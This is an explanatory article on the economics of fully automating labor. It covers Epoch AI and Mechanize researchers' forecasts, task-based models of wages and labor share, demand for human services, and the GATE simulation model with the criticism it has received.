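# Full automation of labor: the arguments of Epoch AI researchers and of economists who study AGI

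## What full automation of labor means and who expects it

Full automation of labor means that machines can do every task that people do for pay, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. No economy has come close to it. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over many tasks, workers have moved to others, and wages have risen over the long run. Some AI researchers and economists now argue that sufficiently capable AI would break this pattern. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could look for a job that machines couldn't do, but under full automation no such job would exist.

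The fear that machines will put everyone out of work is about two centuries old. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that around 1820 the economist David Ricardo welcomed the new machines at first but then came to expect this outcome. Ricardo was right that the jobs of his day would disappear, but Imas said the share of prime-age Americans in work is higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services that other people provided.

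Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and at the research organization Epoch AI, cautioned in the same interview against relying too heavily on that record because, in a sense, nothing has yet been completely automated. A factory may run with hardly any workers, but people still contribute to the machines and materials it uses. Trammell looks at the share of income that goes to owners of capital along a product's whole supply chain. For American computers and electronics, that share has stayed at around 50 percent, while complete automation would push it to 100 percent. History therefore offers examples only of partial automation, and the dispute depends largely on economic models.

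### The basic terms

Economists who study automation often divide jobs into tasks, which are single pieces of work such as booking a flight. Software that books flights changes a travel agent's job without ending it, because the job includes many other tasks. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, pointed out to Patel in April 2025 that booking makes up only a small part of the job.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of labor. Suppose four bakers make 440 loaves a day and a fifth brings the total to 500. The fifth adds 60 loaves, so each baker earns the value of 60 loaves, ignoring the cost of flour. If the owner paid less, another bakery would offer more. Trammell and Korinek (2020) give this reasoning for the general case in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. The figure of 60 depends on the bakers' skill, the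 ovens and the alternatives to hiring bakers. If a robot did the same work for the price of ten loaves a day, no owner would pay a baker the price of 60.

The labor share is the part of total income that goes to wages. In the bakery, five bakers at 60 loaves each take 300 of the 500, or 60 percent, and the owner of the ovens takes the rest. That is also roughly the figure for whole economies, and it has moved remarkably little since the Industrial Revolution. The labor share and the wage are tied together by simple arithmetic:

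wage = labor share × total output ÷ number of workers

Wages can rise or fall when the labor share drops close to zero, depending on how much output grows. If output is 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, workers receive 60. If output then grows a hundredfold while the labor share drops to 1 percent, they receive 100. If output grows only tenfold, the same 1 percent gives them 10.

How the labor share changes depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers raise the relative amount of an input they use when it becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are gross complements, and the scarcer input limits output. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with food, which other goods replace poorly. People spent a larger share of their incomes on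 food when it was much scarcer. When the elasticity is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and output can keep growing through increases in the plentiful input alone. Factory goods and handmade goods are an example, since people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as factories made more of them. Perfect substitutes, the extreme case, replace each other at a fixed rate however much of each a buyer uses, as two five-dollar bills replace a ten.

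Most estimates suggest that capital and labor are complements today, with an elasticity of substitution no greater than one. As machines accumulate, workers become relatively scarce, which supports their pay. Full automation would make capital and labor perfect substitutes.

The last two terms, absolute advantage and comparative advantage, concern trade between unequal producers. For example, a chef might be able to cook 12 meals or wash 60 plates in an hour, while a kitchen porter could cook 2 meals or wash 40 plates. The chef has an absolute advantage in both jobs because she is better at each. But she gives up one meal for every 5 plates she washes, while the porter gives up one meal for every 20. The porter therefore has a comparative advantage in washing up, which means he gives up less of other goods to do it. The restaurant does better with the porter at the sink, even though the chef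 washes faster. Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people would still find work beside machines that outdo them at everything. It does not determine how much that work would pay, and Matthew Barnett, another former Epoch researcher, argues that the pay could fall below what a person needs to live.

### Office work, unemployment and living standards

Predictions about AI and jobs often concern something narrower than full automation. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would still leave nursing, plumbing and construction to people until robots could do that work. The term AGI (artificial general intelligence) does not settle which is meant, because authors define it differently. Barnett uses it for technology that can replace human workers in all labor tasks, including physical ones. The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic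 Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), defines it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. AGI in this second sense could exist for years before full automation, although Trammell and Korinek suggest that it might help engineers find ways to automate the remaining work.

Full automation is also different from mass unemployment. It describes what machines can do, and people may keep working beside them if wages adjust. Trammell and Korinek assume that everyone has a job in most of the models in their 2020 paper. They add that readers may interpret a collapse in wages in these models as widespread unemployment in reality, since many people will not work for very little. Partial automation can also hurt workers without causing much unemployment. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, most of whom found other work at lower pay when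 their jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940.

Living standards also depend on income other than wages. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Erdil and Barnett at Epoch, argued to Patel that a large share of Americans own houses or retirement accounts, which would gain enormously from broad automation. Besiroglu also thought wages could stay very high "for a while at least". If wages did fall far enough, the living standards of people with neither property nor savings would depend on transfers from the state or from other people, however rich the economy had become.

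### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett are the best-known advocates of the view that full automation is coming and would transform economic growth. Besiroglu was one of the seven founders named in *Announcing Epoch*, which introduced the organization and its aim of improving forecasts about transformative AI. He met Erdil on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, when he was a graduate student working on economics at Cambridge and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. At Epoch, all three worked with colleagues on GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, released in March 2025.

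A month later, on April 17, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* a startup whose products are meant to enable "the full automation of the economy". They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn by trial and error. The agents would practice using a computer, coordinating with others, changing priorities after an interruption, and finishing long projects that have no clear test of success. The founders measured the market by total wages, which they put at about $18 trillion a year for American workers and about $60 trillion for workers worldwide.

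So the three have a financial interest in the automation they forecast. Patel does too. He invested in Mechanize and disclosed the investment when he published his interview with Erdil and Besiroglu. Fortune reported sharp criticism of the launch. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Barnett had already left Epoch by the time of the launch, and the other two planned to leave within about a month.

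They expect most of the gains from AI to come from automating ordinary work across the whole economy, with growth speeding up as machines, factories and data accumulate together. Many others who expect AI to transform the world soon imagine an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly and everything else follows. Besiroglu compared this to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

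### When Erdil and Besiroglu expected it

In the April 2025 interview, Patel asked when an AI system could fully replace a remote worker. Erdil said around 2045, and meant literally everything a person can do remotely. Besiroglu's guess was about five years, or 20 percent, sooner. Both forecasts leave out physical work, so neither is a date for full automation.

Their main argument was based on how many new capabilities AI had gained as computing power grew. Over roughly ten years, the computing power behind the largest AI models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude, a factor of one billion to ten billion. Besiroglu counted about three big advances in that period, or one for every three orders of magnitude: mastery of complex games, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. He thought an AI that could fully replace a remote worker would need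 several more, such as staying coherent over very long projects, acting independently, and understanding images and sound as humans do. But only three or four further orders of magnitude seemed available before data centers, power plants and chip factories would take up a sizable part of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for only one more advance.

The counting is the weak point, because there is no agreed list of the abilities a remote worker needs, and dividing them up differently would give a different date. Patel objected that the latest advance, reasoning models, had needed only a small amount of extra training on top of existing language models, and that independent action might need little as well. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, since in 2015 it would have required chips, data and techniques that nobody had.

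Patel also cited measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that trend continued to 2030, AI could complete tasks that take a person a month or even a year. Erdil replied that the tasks in such tests are compact and have clear measures of success, whereas real work comes with vague instructions and a large body of existing material. Erdil also did not expect AI to get around this problem by automating AI research first. He argued that research takes more skills than people suppose, and that progress in AI software has depended heavily on more computing power for experiments.

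Both men expected continued progress. Erdil said that AI agents could not yet book a flight properly but probably would by the end of 2025. Besiroglu named results that would shorten the estimate, such as an AI system downloading an unfamiliar new video game and playing it to the end. A few weeks earlier, Barnett and Erdil had discussed their own disagreement over timing in the Epoch podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*

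Models have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Kelly Hong reported on Epoch's test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the organization's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That result fits Erdil's point that a job requires more than the skills at which AI models excel. But the test covered only one employer's work at one point in time, and its result does not show whether a forecast of 2030 is more accurate than a forecast of 2045.

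### Trammell and Korinek's review

Trammell and Anton Korinek instead ask what would follow if machines became good enough substitutes for people, and under which conditions. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford published the first version of their research review in October 2020, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organization that circulates economists' working papers, issued the review in October 2023. They revised it substantially in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026, according to the paper's NBER page.

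In the early versions, Trammell and Korinek offered a guide to a "vast range of possibilities" and claimed in the abstract only that AI may disturb the steady growth and steady labor share of industrial economies. The 2025 abstract opens with the possibility that systems able to automate essentially all work will arrive soon. It also presents a firm result that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. Trammell and Korinek remain undecided on wages. In their view, the direction depends on how much production relies on natural resources, how much output grows when all inputs grow together, and whether new technology mostly improves machines or mostly makes workers more productive.

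They assign no probabilities to these scenarios, and they acknowledge that the economic data do not yet show the expected early signs of such a change. Growth is not accelerating, and capital and labor still behave as complements. But they argue that if engineers can build machines that do all work at *some* cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, even without a sudden leap in AI. They therefore conclude that rapid growth with a plummeting labor share will "likely prevail at some point in the future". The argument assumes that machines can do all work, including newly created tasks, but not that this happens by any particular date.

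Trammell and Korinek have since taken posts at organizations that work on AI. Trammell is a senior researcher at Epoch, according to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, which lists work up to August 2026, and keeps a position at Stanford. Patel had introduced him earlier in the year as Epoch's head of economics. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to do economic research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. His work there includes *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models AI's possible effects on the economy by 2030 as it automates a growing share of cognitive work. In the mildest of the paper's three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In all three, displaced workers can still search for jobs in other occupations, which by definition they could not do under full automation.

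## Task-based models: what changes when no task is left to people

Economists use task-based models to study how automating some kinds of work differs from automating all of them. In these models, output requires many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the approach in 2018. Trammell and Korinek present a simple version that follows later work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

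### How the model works

Machines can do a share b of all tasks, and only people can do the rest. The economy has K units of capital (machines) and L units of labor. On a task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one of them limits total output.

As long as capital is plentiful, employers don't waste labor on tasks that machines can do. Capital spreads evenly over the machine tasks, so each gets K/b, and labor spreads evenly over the human tasks, so each gets L/(1−b). Output is then:

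Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is negative, and the lower it is, the less one task can make up for another. A value of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The formula holds while K/b is at least as large as L/(1−b), meaning each machine task gets at least as much work as each human task. If K/b is smaller than that, the human tasks don't require all the available labor, so some people work on tasks that machines also do. One more worker then adds exactly as much output as one more unit of capital, so the two are perfect substitutes at the margin.

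A made-up economy with 100 units of capital, 1 unit of labor and ρ = −1 illustrates what happens as machines become able to do more tasks. The figures are not estimates.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Work on each machine task | Work on each human task | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 90% | 111 | 10 | 55 | 30.5 | 55% |
| 99% | 101 | 100 | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |
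| 100% | 101 | no such tasks | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |

In the first row, the machine tasks get a hundred times as much work as the human ones, and most of that work is useless because too little work is done on the human tasks. When machines take over more tasks, the same worker has fewer to do, so each human task gets 10 units of work instead of 2. Output rises about fourteenfold and the wage nearly eightfold, even though the labor share drops. Trammell and Korinek point out that automation in this model has the same effect as technology that makes workers more productive. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate. The model can therefore explain why wages rose for two centuries while machines took over one task after another.

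The wage peaks when machines can do almost exactly 90 percent of the tasks. It falls to about 19 at 95 percent and to 1 at 99 percent. Machines still can't do some tasks at that point, but these are so few that labor is no longer scarce.

If machines can do 90 percent of tasks and investors add machines without limit, output and the wage both approach 100, and the labor share approaches 100 percent. Machine work becomes so plentiful that a little more of it adds almost nothing to output, which is limited by the human tasks. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage would be about 2,550 even if people did only 1 percent of the tasks. If machines took over that last 1 percent, the wage would drop to 1.

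Both sides of the dispute over full automation use task-based models. GATE contains one, and so does Acemoglu's cautious ten-year forecast of AI's effects. The two sides disagree about how many tasks machines will take over, and the long-run result depends on whether any are left to people.

### Automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) studied how an economy might change as machines take over more tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. In their model, the maximum complexity machines can handle rises steadily, much as chips have improved. Wages then depend on whether automation makes labor less scarce faster than investment in more machines makes it scarcer.

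Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, each starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. In "business as usual", machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain for people. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages grow at roughly the same rate.

Two other scenarios end in AGI, by which Korinek and Suh mean machines that can do everything people can. Their timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task, while economic growth climbs to 18 percent a year. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

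In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that people still do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse here too, but by about the ninth year the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again, and wages start to recover.

Even an endless supply of human tasks therefore protects wages only if machines take over those tasks more slowly than capital grows. Under Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values, the limit is 18 percent of the remaining tasks per year, and wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent. Automation under business as usual is far slower than either rate, so somewhat faster automation would help workers in this model. Once machines can do everything, wages fall to the same level no matter how much people save and invest.

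Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, but they caution that economists can't tell from present data where wages would end up. Economists can observe what capital and labor produce together, but different formulas fit those observations equally well. With ρ = −1, for example, economists can assume workers are ten times more productive and adjust another term to compensate. The new formula fits the same data but gives a wage 100 times higher under full automation. The final wage of 1 in the table likewise comes from assuming that a worker does as much as one unit of capital.

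Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that the labor share at which wages peak depends only on capital per worker, provided that markets are competitive and doubling both capital and labor doubles output. In the made-up economy this share is 55 percent. They estimate that the actual labor share is still above the level at which wages peak in all twelve industrialized countries they examined, so further automation should raise average wages. They also attribute about 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. These estimates concern small changes from the present position and provide little evidence about an economy that is running out of human tasks.

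Korinek and Suh assume a pace at which machines take over tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) instead derives that pace from the data that AI systems learn from. Workers produce this data whenever they do a task, so they gradually train the systems that replace them.

Farboodi and colleagues show that whether automation becomes complete depends partly on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. If they are poor substitutes, the economy keeps needing the tasks that machines haven't learned. People keep doing those tasks, and the data they produce eventually let machines take over everything. Long-run wages then stagnate. If tasks are good substitutes and extra data soon lose their value, capital concentrates on a few tasks with plenty of data, some work stays human, and wages keep growing. But machines eventually take over everything in either case if data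 from each task help with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

Even then, without growth in capital, the share of tasks that people do falls more and more slowly, by a fixed proportion each time the elapsed time doubles. Machines could do the last tasks, but employers leave them to people because labor is cheaper there.

### Whether new tasks can keep people employed

Most of these models keep the list of tasks fixed, but the real list has kept growing. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasize that technology has created new tasks as well as automated old ones. David Autor and co-authors documented this in 2024 with examples such as web development and data science, which replaced some of the work machines had taken. In the 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas writes that six out of ten jobs people hold today did not exist in 1940. If new human tasks appeared as fast as machines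 took over old ones, full automation would never arrive.

Trammell and Korinek accept this history, and they warn that counting tasks in current databases could make full automation look much closer than it is. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines that matched all of them could do any new task a person could do as soon as someone invented it.

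Korinek and Suh make a similar argument by breaking jobs into very small pieces. On this view, new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Prompt engineering, for example, is the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result, judging it and perhaps trying again, all of which people did before the job existed.

The argument is convincing if machines match every human ability, but tests on existing tasks can't establish that they do. A machine might pass all of them and still lack an ability that a future job requires. New tasks could also keep labor scarce for decades before machines catch up.

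Trammell has doubts about dividing work into tasks. He told Epoch AI's Anson Ho that Zeira's model came out a year after O*NET, an American database of the tasks in each occupation, and that economists with different data would probably have built a different model. He gave an example he had heard from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Suppose she has to email him about a problem and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could write the email faster, but she would have to study its wording before the call, so she is better off writing it herself. If each task were tested separately, AI would appear able to take over half of this work, but in practice she would keep doing both tasks herself until AI could also handle the call.

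If much of the economy works like this, the effects of AI will come later and more suddenly than forecasts based on counting tasks predict. Trammell thinks they could also be larger. A person who does related tasks learns something from each that helps with the next, but only up to the amount of work one person can do. A large AI system could apply what it learns across far more work. The smooth rise in automation that most models assume may therefore be misleading, and a slow start would be weak evidence that later effects will be small.

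### Services that people want from other people

People might still do some work even if machines had every human ability, because buyers want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as candidates. Full automation in the strict sense would then never happen. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of it could keep wages growing.

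Imas expects this part of the economy, which he calls the relational sector, to become very important. As food became cheap, people could eat only so much more of it, and farming's share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. Imas thinks the same will happen to everything machines can make, and that spending will shift toward teachers, nurses, therapists, hospitality and craft. He accepts that labor's share of income may shrink, but not to zero.

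His evidence includes an experiment, run with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI had contributed to a print and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-made prints by 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. He later told Patel that having one copy or 500 made no difference for AI prints, which is a stronger result than the one in the essay.

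Other evidence is less favorable. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people judge a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Readers rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in how long readers spent on it or how much they would pay to finish it. People may say they prefer human work without being willing to pay more for it. Neither experiment can show what share of their income much richer people would spend on human work.

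Trammell showed in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by the research organization Forethought, that even a mild preference for human services could in principle be enough for them to receive most spending. In his example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human services can add at most 1 more. With one unit of each, human services receive about 9 percent of spending. If machine goods increase to five units while human services stay at one, that share rises to 52 percent. With ten units of machine goods it reaches 99 percent, because people have so many that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

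Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to fall toward zero in the long run, though he takes no position in the essay on whether wages would fall too. Human services would compete for spending with other scarce things, such as minerals and natural beaches, and with lawsuits, marketing and weapons, on which people spend more when their rivals do. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and Trammell thinks they would still prefer it if the driver cost nothing. Time is also limited, so an evening at a human concert might mean giving up machine-made entertainment that was much better in every way except that no human performed it.

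His main reason is that machines will also supply new kinds of goods. He asked Patel to imagine an economist in medieval Mongolia who considered only the goods of the time. This economist might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this pattern to continue, "though it could go either way".

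Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor spends much of the day on paperwork and phone calls, and machines could do all of that while patients still paid to hear a diagnosis from a person. In the essay he counts nearly 50 million Americans, far more than work as singers, in fields such as education, care and hospitality, where he thinks the human part will matter more as machines take over the rest. But the figure covers everyone in those fields, including people whose work customers might gladly leave to a machine. Trammell also notes that the labor share could be high while most people earned little, if a few star entertainers received most of the money.

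Evidence from computing partly supports both sides. Patel said the number of transistors in the world had grown at least a trillionfold while computing's share of the economy had shrunk, so a good can become extremely plentiful without taking over people's budgets. But he also said an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had created new uses for it. Imas proposes surveys to measure how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service. These would help with today's services, but Patel pointed out that nobody can measure demand for goods that don't exist yet.

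## The GATE model: assumptions, predictions and criticism

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how the world economy might change as AI takes over more of its tasks. It calculates the pace of automation from how much the world invests in computing, which in turn depends on how much automation pays. Korinek and Suh instead choose a pace and work out what follows. Erdil started the GATE project, and its central idea comes from a review that he and Besiroglu wrote two years earlier.

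### Labor that investment can multiply

An economy can build more machines whenever it saves more, but its human workforce grows only as fast as its population. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace workers would remove this limit, because investors could then add workers by buying chips. They asked whether this would cause explosive growth, defined as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year, compared with the usual rate of about 3 percent.

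Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that inventions would make growth accelerate. A second factory with its own workers and machines can copy the first, so doubling workers and machines should roughly double output. But a larger workforce also invents more, and every factory can use an invention at once, so output more than doubles. The extra output pays for more chips and machines, and growth keeps accelerating. Inventions get harder to find over time, which weakens the effect. Using an estimate of how much harder, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate if doubling workers and machines raised output by only a little over 60 percent before counting new inventions.

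Their second argument does not depend on new inventions. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and a computer that did the same would have cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If a digital worker cost that little, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If it performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth becomes unlikely until chips get cheaper. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that so much demand would cause.

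Partial automation could also produce a one-time jump in output. If machines did unlimited work on 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise a hundredfold. Growth could be explosive for a while if this happened within a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because all the computing hardware in the world could at the time have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

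Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Governments might restrict AI, but the two researchers think controls would work about as well as those on nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without stopping it. They also mention England's bans on exporting industrial machinery. People smuggled machines and blueprints abroad for decades, and England gave up the bans in the 1840s. Land and energy will eventually limit growth, but the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and built-up land covers less than 2 percent of its habitable area.

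Two other objections are harder to dismiss. The first is that some tasks, such as general physical work, might take many decades longer to automate than others, which would spread the gains over too long a period for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that automating the last tasks brings the largest gains, because until then those tasks limit total output. This reply works only if machines eventually take over those tasks. The second objection is that people might have to keep supervising AI systems they can't trust. If a quarter of tasks still needed people for this reason and the elasticity between tasks were one third, even unlimited machine work on the rest would raise output only eightfold.

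Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They gave about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, but cautioned against high confidence in that figure.

### How GATE works

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of investing in labor into a simulation with a feedback loop. Each year the economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This spending increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the operations, effective compute doubles. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only when someone buys the new chips. Adding chips quickly raises costs steeply, and the simulated economy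 loses about 30 percent of its chips each year to wear and obsolescence.

Part of the effective compute goes into training AI systems, and the size of the largest training run determines f, the share of tasks that AI can do. The share starts at 10 percent. In Epoch AI's default settings, it begins to rise when the largest training run reaches roughly 10^30.6 effective operations, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. Letting an AI system compute for longer on a difficult task can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

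The effective compute left over from training runs digital workers. Their number on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person:

digital workers = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute required per worker

The computing power needed to run a digital worker varies enormously by task. GATE starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, which would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI were already capable of doing it.

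People and digital workers are perfect substitutes on any task that AI can do, so GATE adds their numbers together. It then combines all tasks into one quantity of effective labor, T, in the same way as the task-based models:

T = [∫ (Lᵢ + Nᵢ)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Here Lᵢ and Nᵢ are the people and digital workers on task i, and Nᵢ is zero on tasks that AI can't do. Output is:

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

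K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, and F is a fixed factor such as land. A, the general level of technology, stays constant. Part of the output pays for more chips, research and capital, and the cycle repeats.

| Setting | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| Effective operations needed for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Share of tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
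| ρ, how well one task can make up for another | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| α, the importance of ordinary capital | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| μ, the importance of the fixed factor | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

The default ρ corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, so tasks are complements. With the default μ of zero, land and natural resources do not limit output.

GATE offers two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI can't do. In the alternative, each worker can do only one task and can't move to another when AI takes it over. According to GATE's formulas, if the stock of ordinary capital stays the same, unlimited digital workers on half of all tasks would roughly triple output when displaced workers can move, but only double it when they can't. At 90 percent of tasks, output would rise about 45-fold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

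An imaginary planner makes all the decisions in GATE, choosing how much to consume and invest each year to make an average household as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner knows that full automation will come and exactly how much compute it will take.

### What the simulations predict

Epoch AI (2025), announcing *GATE*, reported that investment in computing could exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Much of this spending comes before AI produces much value, because the model's planner is preparing for full automation. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the simulated economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, output grows roughly 6 to 60 percent a year, 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3 percent.

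In GATE's default run, growth accelerates long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that it exceeds 30 percent a year once AI can do between 50 and 70 percent.

In the default run, AI investment also jumps immediately to 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI called this unrealistic and linked it to the assumption that software alone can replace people at every task, when many tasks would also require robots. It recommended using GATE to understand how investment, automation and growth affect one another, and warned against treating the results as precise predictions. The documentation also states that the results are not Epoch's own forecasts.

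### What GATE leaves out

GATE can't provide evidence that full automation will happen, because its builders assumed that it would. In the model, any task becomes automatable once there is enough effective compute. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this, for example by assigning equal odds to full automation and to a limit of 30 percent of tasks. But Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues designed this option so that full automation always turns out to be possible, and the uncertainty only makes the planner invest more cautiously.

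The documentation describes a way around this. A user can have the planner assume that AI will never do more than, say, 80 percent of tasks, and the simulation then stops at that limit. Epoch AI says the results up to that point are generally similar if the limit is high enough. Later results would be very different because the remaining human tasks would hold back output. Since GATE includes no general technological progress, long-run growth would eventually slow to the growth rate of the human workforce.

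The compute needed for full automation is also very uncertain. GATE's default value comes from a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The highest value GATE offers is 100 million times the lowest. Effective compute is itself a simplification. GATE leaves out the limit imposed by the time needed to move data between chips, which Erdil and a co-author found in 2024 could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. GATE also assumes that developers never run short of training data.

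GATE doesn't include wages, prices or interest rates, so it can't show whether workers gain or lose from automation. Its list of tasks is fixed, which rules out the new kinds of work that Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasize. It also doesn't distinguish physical tasks from other tasks. Tasks differ only in how much compute they require, so a plumber's work and an accountant's could become automatable at the same time.

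Some omissions make GATE's predictions too conservative. AI systems that do research might improve medicine, materials and other technologies, which would raise growth, but GATE includes research only on chips and algorithms. Epoch also warns that the model will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. For example, spending on training in the model drops to zero once AI can do everything people do, although AI systems might still learn to do valuable things people can't.

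### The dispute over the forecast for 2027

In its default run, GATE predicts that world output will grow by 23 percent in 2027. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) put the probability of such growth at about one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Fradkin doubted that countries could expand housing or change medical testing so quickly. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise at that rate on average across the whole economy, including work such as cleaning and mining ore by hand.

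Benzell thought the relation between compute and automation was the most important part of GATE, but its builders simply chose a curve for it. He also objected that the model assumes the same elasticity of substitution between every pair of tasks, when nobody knows how to measure it for a pair such as trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin used their podcast as an example of what such a formula can miss. Software now writes the transcripts, but without it they probably wouldn't have had any, so automating the task added little.

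Benzell did not know where the starting figure of 10 percent automated tasks came from. The *GATE* paper explains that the builders inferred it partly from the share of world output that went to computing and partly from a study of automation in the United States between 1987 and 2017. The criticism of ρ, which sets how well one task can make up for another, is harder to answer. The default value of ρ comes from estimates of something different, how well capital replaces labor in the American economy. The value also never changes, although AI that helps experienced workers today might later replace them. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship is probably much more complex.

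Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho, an Epoch researcher, defended GATE in June 2025. They called growth of 23 percent in 2027 "extremely unlikely" but argued that the model's broader lesson still holds. To test this, they ran the model with three optional assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change tasks. Simulated growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asia's most rapid growth in the twentieth century. It became explosive around the point of full automation.

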